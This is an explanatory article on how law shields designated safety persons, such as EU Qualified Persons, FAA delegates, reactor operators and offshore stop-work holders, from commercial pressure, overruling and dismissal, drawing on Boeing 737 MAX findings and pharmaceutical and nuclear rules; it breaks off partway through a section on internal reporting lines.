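# Legal protection of designated safety persons against commercial pressure and dismissal

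## Who are designated safety persons, and what pressure do they face?

A designated safety person is someone a company must name, by law or as a condition of its licence, to approve, check or stop safety-critical work. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms all have them, and most are employees of the company whose work they judge. The law gives them refusal power, the legal ability to withhold a required approval or halt work, but how well it protects them when they use it varies widely. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same issue, since their safety staff may also have to tell their employer that a product should be delayed.

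*Too much pressure* (2017), a blog post from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, describes Jane, a fictional laboratory worker at a medicine factory. On a Friday afternoon, she tests a batch and gets a low result, 83 percent, on an assay, which measures how much active ingredient a sample contains. Her senior colleagues tell her that the product has caused no trouble for years. Someone suggests that she retest the samples and report before the weekend so that the batch can go out.

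In an extension of the regulator's example, the retest passes and the file reaches the Qualified Person (QP), the named expert who must certify each batch of a medicine in the EU or UK before its release. The QP refuses to certify the batch because the two results disagree and the file doesn't explain the first one. Hospitals are waiting for the batch, and the sales department has promised a date. Nobody can show that the medicine would hurt anyone, and it may well be good, but the company cannot lawfully sell it without the QP's certificate.

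### The roles

The QP decides on each batch separately. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the QP must ensure that every batch complies with the law of the country where it is certified, the product's marketing authorisation, and Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, calls this legal responsibility unique. In Britain, the Joint Professional Bodies' *QP Code of Practice* (2025) adds ethical and professional duties towards patients.

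In aviation, some designated safety persons approve new aircraft and others release repaired ones. In the United States, an ODA unit member is a manufacturer's employee who inspects or certifies aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under an Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members. Some members approve designs and witness tests while others inspect finished aircraft, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, written by an outside panel that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA relies on them because it lacks the staff to do the reviews itself, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that the delegated share of certification work on large aircraft projects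 routinely passes 90 percent. Maintenance certifying staff sign the release that lets an aircraft fly again after repair.

At a nuclear power plant, a senior reactor operator, individually licensed by the regulator, directs the people at the controls and decides on the spot whether the reactor keeps running or shuts down. Hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms that use radioactive material have a radiation safety officer. A US licensee must appoint this officer to run its radiation protection programme, and the officer can step in when work becomes unsafe.

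The operator of a US offshore oil or gas facility must identify who holds "ultimate work authority", the final say over operations there. Everyone else on board has stop-work authority, the right to halt work that seems imminently dangerous. The holder of ultimate work authority decides when halted work may resume.

These jobs differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A batch without a QP's certificate stays in the warehouse, and an aircraft without a signature stays on the ground, but a reactor or drilling rig keeps running until somebody intervenes. So a QP under pressure has to resist people who want a signature, whereas a reactor operator has to take a visible and expensive step, often within minutes and with incomplete information.

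### Why the employer wants a different answer

Delay costs the company money now, and the amount is easy to work out. The harm that a refusal might prevent is uncertain, would come later, and would fall largely on patients, passengers or neighbours.

Releasing a product on schedule can be in a company's financial interest but against the public's, even when nobody is malicious or careless. Suppose a delay would cost €2 million, while going ahead carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of €5 billion in harm, of which the company would bear €500 million. The company's expected loss from going ahead is €500,000, less than the cost of delay, so it releases the product. But the expected loss to everyone is €5 million, so it should have waited. More generally, this conflict arises whenever the cost of delay is more than *p* × *L* but less than *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of serious harm,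 *H* is the total harm, and *L* is the part the company would eventually pay for. In practice, the people arguing over a release rarely agree on *p*.

Contracts can worsen the conflict by attaching a financial penalty to a safety decision years in advance. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines in December 2011 that it would pay $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the new model and the older 737 interchangeably. Boeing would also reimburse some of the cost of simulator training if the FAA required it. After that, an engineer's finding that pilots needed more training could cost Boeing money. The Committee found that Boeing left one safety feature, a backup calculation of airspeed, off the MAX partly because of cost and partly to avoid simulator training.

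The same report shows that a company can decline to act on a warning when the person giving it has no refusal power. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, urged the company to pause production because he thought the pace was exhausting workers and causing mistakes. He had no authority to order a pause himself. He raised his concerns with the head of the 737 programme, and later with the general counsel, the chief executive and the board, but Boeing did not change the production rate. The Committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either of the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, so the case does not show that a pause would have saved lives.

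The company's interest in releasing a batch can also coincide with the public's, because patients suffer when a medicine runs out. The ECA Academy's *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* summarises a survey that the association sent to its members. It asked nearly 1,800 QPs whether they would certify a batch when inspectors had formally declared a site in its supply chain non-compliant with GMP, and 413 answered. To avoid a shortage, 44 percent would. If the medicine was critical, meaning that patients with a grave illness had no suitable alternative, 60 percent would. More than 90 percent thought they would have to contact the authorities first. Fewer than a quarter of those asked replied, and the question did not concern bullying by managers. The answers still matter for any scheme of protection, because a manager who says "patients need this"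 may be applying pressure, may be right, or both.

### The forms that pressure takes

Interference is the general term for pressure, threats or conflicting duties that managers use to sway a designated safety person's decision. The FAA also uses the term "undue pressure". Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm imposed afterwards because someone refused or raised a concern. In practice the two overlap, because punishing one person for refusing also pressures colleagues who see it, even without a further threat.

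The most direct form of pressure is a demand tied to the schedule. The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. In an earlier case, the FAA (2020) accused Boeing managers in South Carolina of putting undue pressure on unit members. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers at Airplane Plant* (2020), managers allegedly pushed for inspections of an aircraft that was not yet eligible and harassed people to make them inspect faster.

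Pressure through pay is slower and harder to trace. After the MAX crashes, Boeing reorganised its unit to keep managers with delivery targets further away from unit members. The FAA panel judged in 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly over salary and furlough ranking, the order in which employees lose work when the company cuts back. The panel also looked at the yearly audit of engineers' delegated work. An engineer's company supervisor takes part in that audit and also has authority over the engineer's pay and career, so the supervisor can apply pressure without mentioning a particular approval.

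Pressure can also take the form of career setbacks. Interviewees told the panel about limited prospects, changed behaviour from their managers and new assignments they had not asked for. In the South Carolina case, according to Claims Journal, the FAA alleged that Boeing declined to interview a "highly qualified manager" for a promotion after that manager had filed a report of undue pressure. Managers can give an innocent explanation for any one of these decisions, and sometimes it will be true.

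A company can also look for someone more willing to comply. The South Carolina allegations include threats to replace workers. Where several people hold the same authority, a manager may not need to remove anyone, and can instead send the next file to a colleague who asks fewer questions. A refusal is therefore much less useful if it binds only the person who made it rather than the whole company.

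Dismissal is the last resort, and the company will seldom give the refusal as the reason. It can cite a reorganisation, weak performance or a breakdown of trust. The former employee then has to show the real reason, usually with documents the company holds.

Safety persons can also face pressure over what they tell the regulator. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, Bruno Seigle-Murandi claimed that the former head of Roche's Irish subsidiary pressed him to "lie" to the Irish medicines regulator, and an adjudicator found that Roche had penalised him after he made a disclosure to that regulator. His complaint rested on whistleblowing law, not on the QP's role, but QPs deal with the same regulators and can meet the same demand. Pressure can also arise even when nobody behaves badly, as when an engineer helps to design a part for the company and then has to decide, for the FAA, whether it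 complies. The FAA (2021) did not know how often this happened and proposed an assessment to find out.

### How common the pressure is

The most detailed public figures on this pressure come from surveys of one group, ODA unit members at Boeing. Boeing ran the earliest of these surveys in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave it to the House committee.

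| Survey | Who answered | Pressure | Fear of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 (House Transportation Committee) | Over 520 ODA members | 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure | 29% had concerns about the consequences |
| Boeing, 2019 (Aviation Week) | 60% of about 1,000 members | 40.1% encountered or perceived interference | 37.1% had concerns about retaliation |
| Integrity Lab for Boeing, 2022 (Aviation Week) | 71% of about 1,000 members | 13.9% encountered or perceived interference | 24.1% had some concern about retaliation |

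The 29 percent for 2016 comes from a separate letter by the chairs of the House Transportation Committee. Of those who reported pressure that year, 80 percent had faced it in more than one situation. In their comments, they blamed workload, the schedule and the "dual role" of people who served as both company experts and FAA representatives. When the Committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he said that 97 percent of employees understood the process for reporting undue pressure, but this does not show that they could use it safely.

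The fall between 2019 and 2022 looks large, and some of it is probably real, since about half of the 2022 respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem and under 6 percent thought it was getting worse. But Aviation Week cautions against a direct comparison, because Boeing ran the earlier surveys itself, while an outside firm ran the 2022 one and worked out the questions with the FAA. Even the lower figure means roughly a hundred people in a single unit. Reports of interference fell by about two thirds, but worries about retaliation fell by only about one third. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a workplace where staff fear to raise safety concerns a "chilled work environment", and part of Boeing's unit still fit that description.

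In its own, much smaller check in 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 Boeing employees involved in the ODA, and 11 voiced concerns, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). That is about a third, close to Boeing's earlier figures, but 32 interviews are too few to give a reliable percentage for the whole unit. The FAA then planned an anonymous survey of everyone in the unit, which Boeing said it supported.

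All of these figures count people who felt pressure, but far fewer may have given in to it. In both of its 2020 cases, the FAA found that the unit members had done their duty despite the alleged interference and had made sure the aircraft were fit to fly before issuing the certificates. In the case it announced in 2025, the agency did not say whether the unit member signed.

### Five kinds of protection

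The rules that shield designated safety persons fall into five kinds, and each of them answers a different part of the pressure described above.

A designated safety person's power to refuse depends on whether the work legally has to stop when they say no, and whether a superior or a substitute can approve it instead. The reporting line determines who sets their pay, ranks them against colleagues and can move them to another job. Access to the regulator determines whether, when under pressure, they can take the matter outside the company without permission from the managers applying it.

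The fourth kind is a penalty on the company, such as the fines the FAA proposed against Boeing. That money goes to the state, not the employee. The fifth is a remedy for the individual, such as compensation or reinstatement. Remedies usually depend on protected activity, meaning conduct such as reporting or refusing for which a law forbids retaliation.

These protections differ as much in when they take effect as in what they provide. The power to refuse, an independent reporting line and a telephone number at the regulator can all help while the batch is still in the warehouse. Fines and compensation come months or years later, and affect the decision only if the manager or the QP expects them. A QP with a strong veto but no job security can block a batch and then lose the job in the next reorganisation. The decision on the next batch then falls to a successor who knows that the previous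 QP lost the job for blocking one.

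## What gives them the power to refuse, and who can overrule them?

A designated safety person's refusal can have one of three legal effects. If the law requires that person's signature before work goes ahead, the work is unlawful without it. If the person can issue a stop order, work already under way must stop until someone with the authority to restart it does so. If the person can only advise, managers may disagree and carry on.

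Ed Pierson could only advise when he asked Boeing to pause production. Some experts whom companies are legally required to consult can also only advise. Under the EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection, for example, a company that uses radiation must consult a radiation protection expert, but the expert gives "competent advice" and the company decides what to do with it.

A required signature is in theory the strongest of these powers, but how long it can delay a determined manager depends on how many other people can sign. If five colleagues have the same authority, the manager may get round a refusal in an afternoon, whereas a stop order that only the government can lift may last for days.

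### Certifying a batch of medicine

The QP's power to refuse comes from a required signature. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) bars a company from getting an authorisation to make medicines in the EU unless it has at least one QP. Article 48 makes this a continuing duty, and Article 49 sets the QP's qualifications. Article 51 contains the power to refuse, though it is worded as a duty to certify. The QP must enter each certificate in a register, which inspectors can examine for at least five years. Britain has kept essentially the same arrangement in its Human Medicines Regulations 2012.

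Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU guidance on certification and batch release, an uncertified batch stays in quarantine, and the company needs a physical or electronic barrier to keep it out of saleable stock. The QP may delegate many of the checks and rely on the company's quality system, but must have good grounds for relying on it and must certify each batch personally.

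The guidance lets the QP certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation during production, provided that the batch meets its registered specifications and someone has properly investigated the deviation and assessed its effect. A manager can therefore argue in good faith that a deviation is harmless. If the batch fails a registered specification, the QP cannot certify it, and the company would have to ask the regulator to change the specification.

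Article 51 makes the QP responsible "without prejudice to" the QP's relationship with the company. A chief executive cannot take over that responsibility and certify the batch. But the QP otherwise remains an ordinary employee or contractor, and nothing in Articles 48 to 52 restricts dismissal. The directive doesn't require the QP to be independent of the owner either, and an owner who has the qualifications may serve as the QP.

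The EU has just replaced this directive with Directive 2026/2649, which appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). The reform enters into force on 23 December and most of it applies from December 2028, according to Europa Press's news report *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. Until then, the existing rules continue, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

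The reform still requires a QP to certify every batch. Article 153 of the compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in February repeats this duty, and Article 151 repeats the duty to have at least one QP. Arthur Cox reports that the final texts carry forward the framework the EU institutions had agreed.

The largest change to the role concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which a central factory oversees smaller sites that carry out some of the production or testing. Under the Council's text, the QP at the central factory is also responsible for the smaller sites, and the company must provide resources in proportion to their number and activity. A smaller site cannot begin production until it is registered, and to register it the company must submit the QP's written confirmation that the company has audited the site for compliance with GMP. The QP can therefore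 block a site from opening by withholding this confirmation, in addition to blocking the release of a batch.

### When one QP refuses and another is willing

In the earlier example, the QP refused to certify a batch because of an unexplained 83 percent assay. Suppose the specification requires 95 to 105 percent and the retest gave 99 percent. The company employs a second QP, with the same authority, who is willing to look at the file.

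The second QP may certify the batch. The directive requires a company to have "at least one" QP, so it allows several, and no article makes one QP's refusal binding on another. The manager doesn't need the first QP's agreement or the regulator's permission.

But the second QP cannot simply sign off on a colleague's work. Under the European Commission's annex, any QP who certifies a batch should know in detail the steps they are taking responsibility for. Investigations into the batch, including those into failed test results, should also have gone far enough to support the certificate. Whether the second QP can properly certify the batch therefore depends on what the investigation finds.

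Suppose the company finds that the analyst diluted the first sample wrongly, as the laboratory's records show, and tests on properly prepared samples all pass. The 83 percent result is then invalid, and the second QP can certify the batch in good conscience. So could the first QP, who had objected because the result was unexplained. Refusals of this kind often end when the company does the work it had hoped to skip.

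If nobody finds a cause, the company cannot discard the first result merely because the second is more convenient. Averaging doesn't help, because the mean of 83 and 99 is 91, still below 95, and an average would hide the disagreement that needs explaining. The low result may reflect a real difference between parts of the batch. While the failed result stands, the QP cannot use the discretion that covers deviations, and a second QP who certifies the batch anyway is declaring something that the file does not support.

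The company must keep both test results, the investigation and its conclusion in the batch records. The second QP's certification goes in the register, but the directive does not require anyone to enter the first QP's refusal there. An inspector who reads only the register will see one ordinary certificate, and would find the disagreement in the batch records only if the first QP had put the objection in writing. Formally rejecting the batch leaves a clearer trail than declining to sign, because GMP requires the company to label and segregate rejected products and to record what it does with them.

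If the batch later harms someone, the second QP is in a worse position than a QP who had missed the problem alone, because the file shows that a colleague saw it first. Under Article 52, member states must enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. National criminal law can add further penalties. The regulator is unlikely to act against the first QP, who certified nothing.

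A company with only one QP will find it harder to get someone else to sign. It may hire a contractor, because the directive requires the "services" of a QP, not an employee. But the national authority must register or approve the new QP, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*. If the company replaces its QP unexpectedly, it must also tell the authority immediately, a duty that the Council's text preserves. It doesn't have to tell the authority when it passes a single file to another QP already in the post, so the regulator is likely to learn that a company has removed a QP, but not that it has bypassed one.

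A company could close most of this gap with an internal rule. The first QP would write down the reasons for refusing, the reasons would stay with the batch, and any QP who later certified it would have to answer them in the certificate. The second QP could still disagree, but would know why the first had refused, and an inspector could judge who was right.

### The American quality control unit

American law requires a similar approval, but from a department. Under the Food and Drug Administration's manufacturing rules (21 CFR 211.22), every drug maker must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject drug products. Another section requires the unit to review and approve each batch's records before the company releases the batch. If the company ships a batch without that approval, the drug is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with it.

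An analyst in the quality control unit cannot veto a batch on her own. If she refuses to approve it, but the head of quality reads the same records and approves it, the unit has approved the batch. The company decides in its written procedures who may sign for the unit, and it can change the list without the FDA's consent. The definition of the unit allows a company to assign the whole job to one person, but the company can also replace that person.

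The American text explicitly allows the unit to reject a product, which makes it firmer on this point than the European text, where the QP's power to refuse follows from the duty to certify only what complies. The American rules also require the company to reject a product that fails its specifications. A head of quality who overrules the analyst in the assay example would have to explain the failed result, just as a second QP would.

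The American system protects the decision from the production department but does not protect the individuals who make it. It also copes better with absence and error, because a good unit has several people checking one another. But section 211.22 does not help an employee who wants to hold out against the rest of the unit.

### Releasing an aircraft

In Europe, certifying staff sign a certificate of release to service after maintenance. Under rule 145.A.50 of the EU's regulations on maintenance organisations, they issue it when they have verified that the organisation has properly done all the work ordered and that there are no known faults that would endanger flight safety.

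If the certifying engineer refuses to release an aircraft, a manager can have the missing work done. Sometimes the organisation can postpone the work instead. The rule allows a release with incomplete maintenance if the aircraft stays within its approved limits, and the organisation must record the omission in the certificate. An airline can therefore fly for a while with a broken part if the approved list allows it to fly without that part, but the certifying engineer cannot go beyond the list to suit the timetable.

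The employer can also ask another engineer to sign, because certifying staff issue the certificate "on behalf of the organisation" and the first engineer has no exclusive claim to the aircraft. American mechanics have much the same problem. In 1997, an Alaska Airlines mechanic ordered the replacement of a worn part, but a later shift retested it and released the aircraft with the old part still fitted. The employer also controls who may sign. European engineers typically hold a personal licence from a national authority, but they need a separate authorisation from their maintenance organisation to certify its work. If the organisation withdraws that authorisation, an engineer can lose the power to refuse while still holding the licence.

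In the United States, federal law prohibits flying a civil aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. An ODA unit member who issues one for a newly built aircraft is exercising the FAA's power, and no manager outside the unit can issue it.

The manager can correct the fault or look for another unit member with authority over the same kind of work. The statute that lets the FAA delegate its work also allows a person affected by a delegate's action to ask the agency to reconsider it. The FAA must reverse the action if it finds it unreasonable or unwarranted. A company that sincerely believes its inspector is being pedantic can appeal this way, but it would have to show the disputed aircraft to the regulator, which a manager who only wants to meet a delivery date may prefer to avoid.

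Since the power belongs to the FAA, the agency can also take it back. It stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and FAA inspectors issued them instead. In September 2025, it allowed the unit to resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. During the FAA's weeks, a Boeing manager who is refused a certificate cannot ask a Boeing employee to issue it instead.

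### Stopping a reactor or a radiation source

A hospital's radiation safety officer can issue a stop order, but the federal rules are vague about how the order ends. Under section 35.24 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on the medical use of radioactive material, once the officer has agreed in writing to take the post, the hospital's management must give the officer enough authority, time, resources and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend or start corrections, and "stop unsafe operations". Management must also set out the officer's authority in writing. The rules for industrial radiography, which uses radiation to look for flaws in metal, also list stopping operations as one of the officer's duties.

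The officer's power thus comes through the employer, and section 35.24 names nobody who must approve a restart. Suppose the officer halts work in a treatment room because a radiation monitor has failed, and the department head wants to treat the waiting patients. Whether the department head may restart depends on the hospital's own procedures and the terms of its licence. If the restart breaks a radiation rule, the hospital is in violation. If managers routinely overturn the officer's decisions, the regulator can also conclude that the hospital never gave the officer sufficient authority. But unlike a medicine without a certificate, the treatment doesn't become unlawful just because the officer objected.

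A reactor operator has more precise support, because much of the decision is made before the shift begins. A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the reactor's operating limits and the equipment that must be working. Under section 50.36 of the Commission's rules, when the plant no longer meets one of these conditions, the company must shut the reactor down or follow the remedy that the specifications allow. Under the standard specifications for one common type of reactor, a company typically has 72 hours to repair one of the plant's two trains of emergency cooling equipment if it stops working. If the company doesn't complete the repair in that time, it has six more hours to take the reactor out of power operation.

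An operator in that situation doesn't have to persuade anybody that the reactor is dangerous. The time limit has expired, so a manager who wants to continue is asking the operator to break the licence. Cases where no limit has clearly been crossed are harder. For these, ANSI N18.7, an industry standard that the Commission endorses, calls for plant rules that give operators the authority and responsibility to shut down the reactor when they judge its safety to be in jeopardy. This gives operators real power to stop the reactor, but it relies on their judgement, which a manager can dispute afterwards in a way that he can't dispute an expired time limit.

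The manager cannot simply take over the controls, because only licensed operators may handle them and only a licensed senior operator may direct those operators. Some plant managers hold a senior licence themselves, so the barrier is competence and legal responsibility rather than rank. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its own licence only if at least one licensed senior operator approves, the public's safety requires it immediately, and no action within the licence would be enough.

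The company mostly decides whether to restart after an ordinary shutdown, subject to its procedures and the technical specifications. Safety limits are the small set of limits that protect the barriers around the radioactive fuel. If the plant exceeds one, section 50.36 forbids operation until the Commission authorises it, so no one inside the company can approve a restart alone.

### Halting work offshore

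Stop-work authority on US offshore facilities comes from section 250.1930 of the federal offshore rules. The section requires every operator to have procedures that give all personnel, from cooks and first-trip contractors to drilling supervisors, "the responsibility and authority" to stop work or decline a task when they see an imminent risk or danger. Such a danger is any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

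Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job is responsible for stopping it in a safe and orderly way, which matters on a rig because abandoning a half-finished operation can be more dangerous than completing the next step. The operator must train new personnel in the procedure and include it in the written safety analysis for each job. The procedures must also include a promise that workers will not face reprisal, but the regulation provides no remedy if the company punishes them anyway.

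The person with ultimate work authority may restart the work after determining that the danger does not exist or has passed. The decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. Section 250.1930 does not require that person to consult the worker, obtain a second opinion or send the written decision to the regulator.

Section 250.1931 requires the operator to ensure everybody on board always knows who the holder is, including when the job passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is working alongside a platform, one person must have authority over the entire operation, which prevents a dispute between two companies about who can shut things down. In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective, without waiting for approval from shore.

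The holder must be on the facility when deciding to resume work. An executive in Houston who wants drilling to restart cannot lift the stop by telephone and has to convince the holder, who has a personal reason to be careful because they would be exposed to any danger. But the operator chooses the holder, and the rule doesn't prevent it from choosing the person who is also responsible for the day's production.

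Suppose a welder smells gas and stops a repair. The holder sends someone with a detector, records a reading of zero and restarts the repair twenty minutes later. If the detector was working and the crew tested the right place, the system has worked as intended. If the holder had instead glanced at the deck and seen nothing wrong, the restart would be just as lawful on paper, and the welder could only decline the task and hope to be proved right.

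In Norway, workers elect a safety delegate to represent them on health and safety, and section 6-3 of the Working Environment Act allows the delegate to halt work. The delegate must believe that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that there is no other way to avert it, and may stop only as much of the work as necessary. The stop lasts until the labour inspectorate, or the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority for offshore work, decides whether the work may continue.

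A Norwegian manager who disagrees with the delegate therefore has to remove the danger or wait for an official to decide, and the company cannot choose who overrules the delegate. The delegate's power is narrower than the American one in other respects. It covers only danger to employees and belongs only to the elected delegate, while the American rule also covers danger to the environment and gives the power to everyone on board.

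### What a manager needs after a refusal

| Who refuses | Legal effect | What a manager needs to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| QP in the EU or UK | Required signature | A certificate from another QP |
| Member of a US drug maker's quality control unit | None alone; the unit's approval is required | Approval by someone else who may sign for the unit |
| European maintenance certifying staff | Required signature | The missing work, a permitted postponement, or a release by another authorised engineer |
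| ODA unit member | Required signature | A certificate from another unit member or from the FAA |
| Radiation safety officer at a US hospital | Stop order | Whatever the hospital's procedures and licence require |
| US reactor operator | Stop order, and often a legal duty to shut down | A licensed crew and compliance with the specifications; after a breached safety limit, the regulator's authorisation |
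| Any worker on a US offshore facility | Stop order | A decision by the holder of ultimate work authority |
| Norwegian safety delegate | Stop order | A decision by the regulator |

In most of these cases, another employee can give the manager the approval that the safety person refused. This can be useful, because safety staff make mistakes, some are overcautious, and a company with no way to correct them would have to take every dispute to the regulator. The second person may also have more expertise. But the company may choose that person after learning who is willing to approve, and see no need to tell anyone about the first refusal.

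### Personal liability

A QP who certifies a bad batch can face suspension and, in some countries, prosecution. A US reactor operator can lose their individual licence. These personal penalties make it easier to refuse, because the safety person can tell a manager "I would be breaking the law" without claiming to judge the risk better. A manager can promise a bonus or offer to take the blame, but the safety person would still face the penalty.

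But liability will not always outweigh the fear of dismissal. Suppose, for illustration, that a QP thinks signing a doubtful file carries a 1 percent chance of ending a career worth €1 million, an expected loss of €10,000. Refusing carries a 10 percent chance of losing the present job, which would cost the QP €150,000 before finding another, an expected loss of €15,000. A QP who considered only the money would sign, because refusing has the larger expected loss.

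In this example, lawmakers could make refusing cheaper than signing in either of two ways. They could double the penalty for a bad certificate, which would raise the expected loss from signing to €20,000. Or they could protect the QP's job, which would reduce the chance of losing it to 5 percent and the expected loss from refusing to €7,500.

Heavier liability and job protection, however, affect the rest of the QP's work differently. Suppose the QP also certifies 300 batches a year that look sound, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of a hidden fault for which the QP will take the blame. That risk costs the QP an average of €3,000 a year at the original penalty and €6,000 at the doubled penalty. Heavier liability therefore makes the post less attractive even to someone who never faces an improper demand. Job protection doesn't add to this risk.

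If too few people want the job, the company may have trouble filling it, or may end up with candidates who have underestimated the risk. The qualifications already limit the supply. According to PharmTech, a QP normally needs a relevant degree and two years of practical experience, which longer university courses can shorten to one year or six months. The reform moves these conditions to an annex, but they "do not bring a real relief", according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. Scarcity gives QPs some bargaining power, since a company that drives out its only QP cannot sell medicines until it finds another. QPs have less of this power at a large company that employs several.

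Liability for signing can also make people refuse too often. A QP who blocks a good batch faces no penalty under medicines law, even if patients go without treatment. But many QPs told the European QP Association that they would certify a problem batch to prevent a shortage, so they evidently consider more than their own liability. Most expected to contact the authorities first, which would spread the responsibility.

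The main financial fear for people who stop work is being blamed for the delay. Under Norwegian law, a safety delegate who halts work under section 6-3 is not liable for the company's resulting losses. A day's lost production on an offshore platform can cost far more than any employee could repay, so without this rule even a remote chance of a claim might deter a delegate from halting work.

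## To whom do they report inside the company?

A safety person who refuses to sign usually still reports afterwards to a manager who reviews their work, recommends their pay and may help decide who is made redundant. If that manager also has a delivery target, the refusal makes the target harder to meet.

Some rules reduce this conflict by separating safety staff from production. Others leave safety staff where they are but give them direct access, the right to take a problem to senior management without going through their own boss. French medicines law makes the safety person a member of senior management.

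### Independence from cost and schedule

The most explicit rule on independence comes from the US nuclear industry. *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, dating from 1970, covers quality assurance, which means checking that others have designed, built and maintained a plant's safety equipment correctly. Under its first criterion, quality assurance staff must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the company has carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

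The criterion requires that the people responsible for quality assurance at a site have direct access to the levels of management they need to do their job, however the organisation is structured. It doesn't prescribe an organisation chart, because plants differ in size and in the work they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same access requirement in its rules on packages for transporting radioactive material.

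Suppose an inspector finds a doubtful weld, and repairing it would delay a plant's restart by two days. The plant manager has promised head office a restart date and wants to accept the weld. The site's quality manager can take the dispute to an executive above the plant manager. The criterion doesn't specify how that executive should decide, and the executive may care about the restart date too.

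Appendix B also bars people from inspecting their own work and auditors from having direct responsibilities in the area they audit. Someone other than the original designer must check a design, but the checker may come from the same organisation.

These requirements protect quality assurance staff, but the senior reactor operator normally belongs to the operations department, which is also responsible for producing electricity. The reporting line therefore offers little help to an operator who refuses to keep the reactor running, and the operator relies on the plant's licence instead.

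In July 2026, the NRC proposed a shorter alternative to Appendix B that companies could choose to follow for some new plants. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), only a plant that repeats an earlier design, without changes to its safety equipment, would qualify. NRC staff told the committee, which advises the agency, that the alternative supports all the attributes of quality in Appendix B. The committee judged the alternative adequate, but its comments on quality assurance mostly concern which plants and equipment the alternative should cover, and don't discuss independence from cost and schedule.

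The proposal would also end NRC oversight of suppliers in some cases, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The company buying the parts would then have to notice if a supplier's quality staff reported to its sales department.

### Where the QP sits

The European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2013) require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other. The head of quality control may approve or reject materials and finished products "as he sees fit". The head of production therefore cannot order the head of quality control to pass a batch, but both may report to a site director who wants it released.

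The guidelines don't give the QP the same independence. The company must show the QP's position on its organisation chart, but can choose that position. The guidelines even allow for a head of production who also performs the QP's duties. In the earlier example, the person who had to meet the delivery date could then also decide whether to certify the batch. The head of quality control could still reject the batch, but the QP's certificate would no longer be an outside check on production.

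Regulators knew that the QP's position was unclear. In October 2011, a working group of EU inspectors published a concept paper on revising the European Commission's Annex 16. The paper listed the QP's place in the organisation and independence from the heads of production and quality control among the subjects on which people wanted clearer guidance. It left both out of the revision because they did not directly concern certification, and suggested that other chapters of the GMP guide, or published questions and answers, could cover them later.

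A revised chapter on personnel took effect in February 2014. It added a requirement to show the QP on the organisation chart. It also allowed companies to appoint a separate head of quality assurance, as the ECA's *EU-GMP Guide* noted at the time. It did not specify whom the QP should be independent of, so the gap that the inspectors identified in 2011 remained. However, department heads should make sure under the chapter that quality problems can reach the appropriate level of management, which gives a QP some basis for demanding a hearing.

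France's public health code requires a drug company to have a responsible pharmacist, who carries out the QP's duties and also oversees matters such as recalls and advertising. The pharmacist must hold a senior management post, which in a public limited company means chief executive or deputy chief executive. The pharmacist can therefore object to an unrealistic launch date when the company is setting it, months before a batch is in the warehouse. The pharmacist must also inform the regulator of certain disagreements with the company's management.

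But a seat in management also creates a conflict of interest, because a deputy chief executive shares responsibility for the company's commercial results. It can also be less secure than an ordinary job. Under French company law, the board can remove a deputy chief executive at any time on the chief executive's proposal, though the deputy can claim damages if the board had no good reason. The responsible pharmacist has more say over deputy pharmacists' jobs, since the company needs the responsible pharmacist's approval to hire one and must consult them before dismissing one.

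### Access to the person in charge

European aviation rules require an aircraft maintenance organisation to have an accountable manager, a named executive with enough authority to ensure that the organisation can pay for the necessary work and do it to the required standard. The organisation must also appoint someone to manage compliance monitoring, the internal audits that check whether it follows the rules. This person has direct access to the accountable manager.

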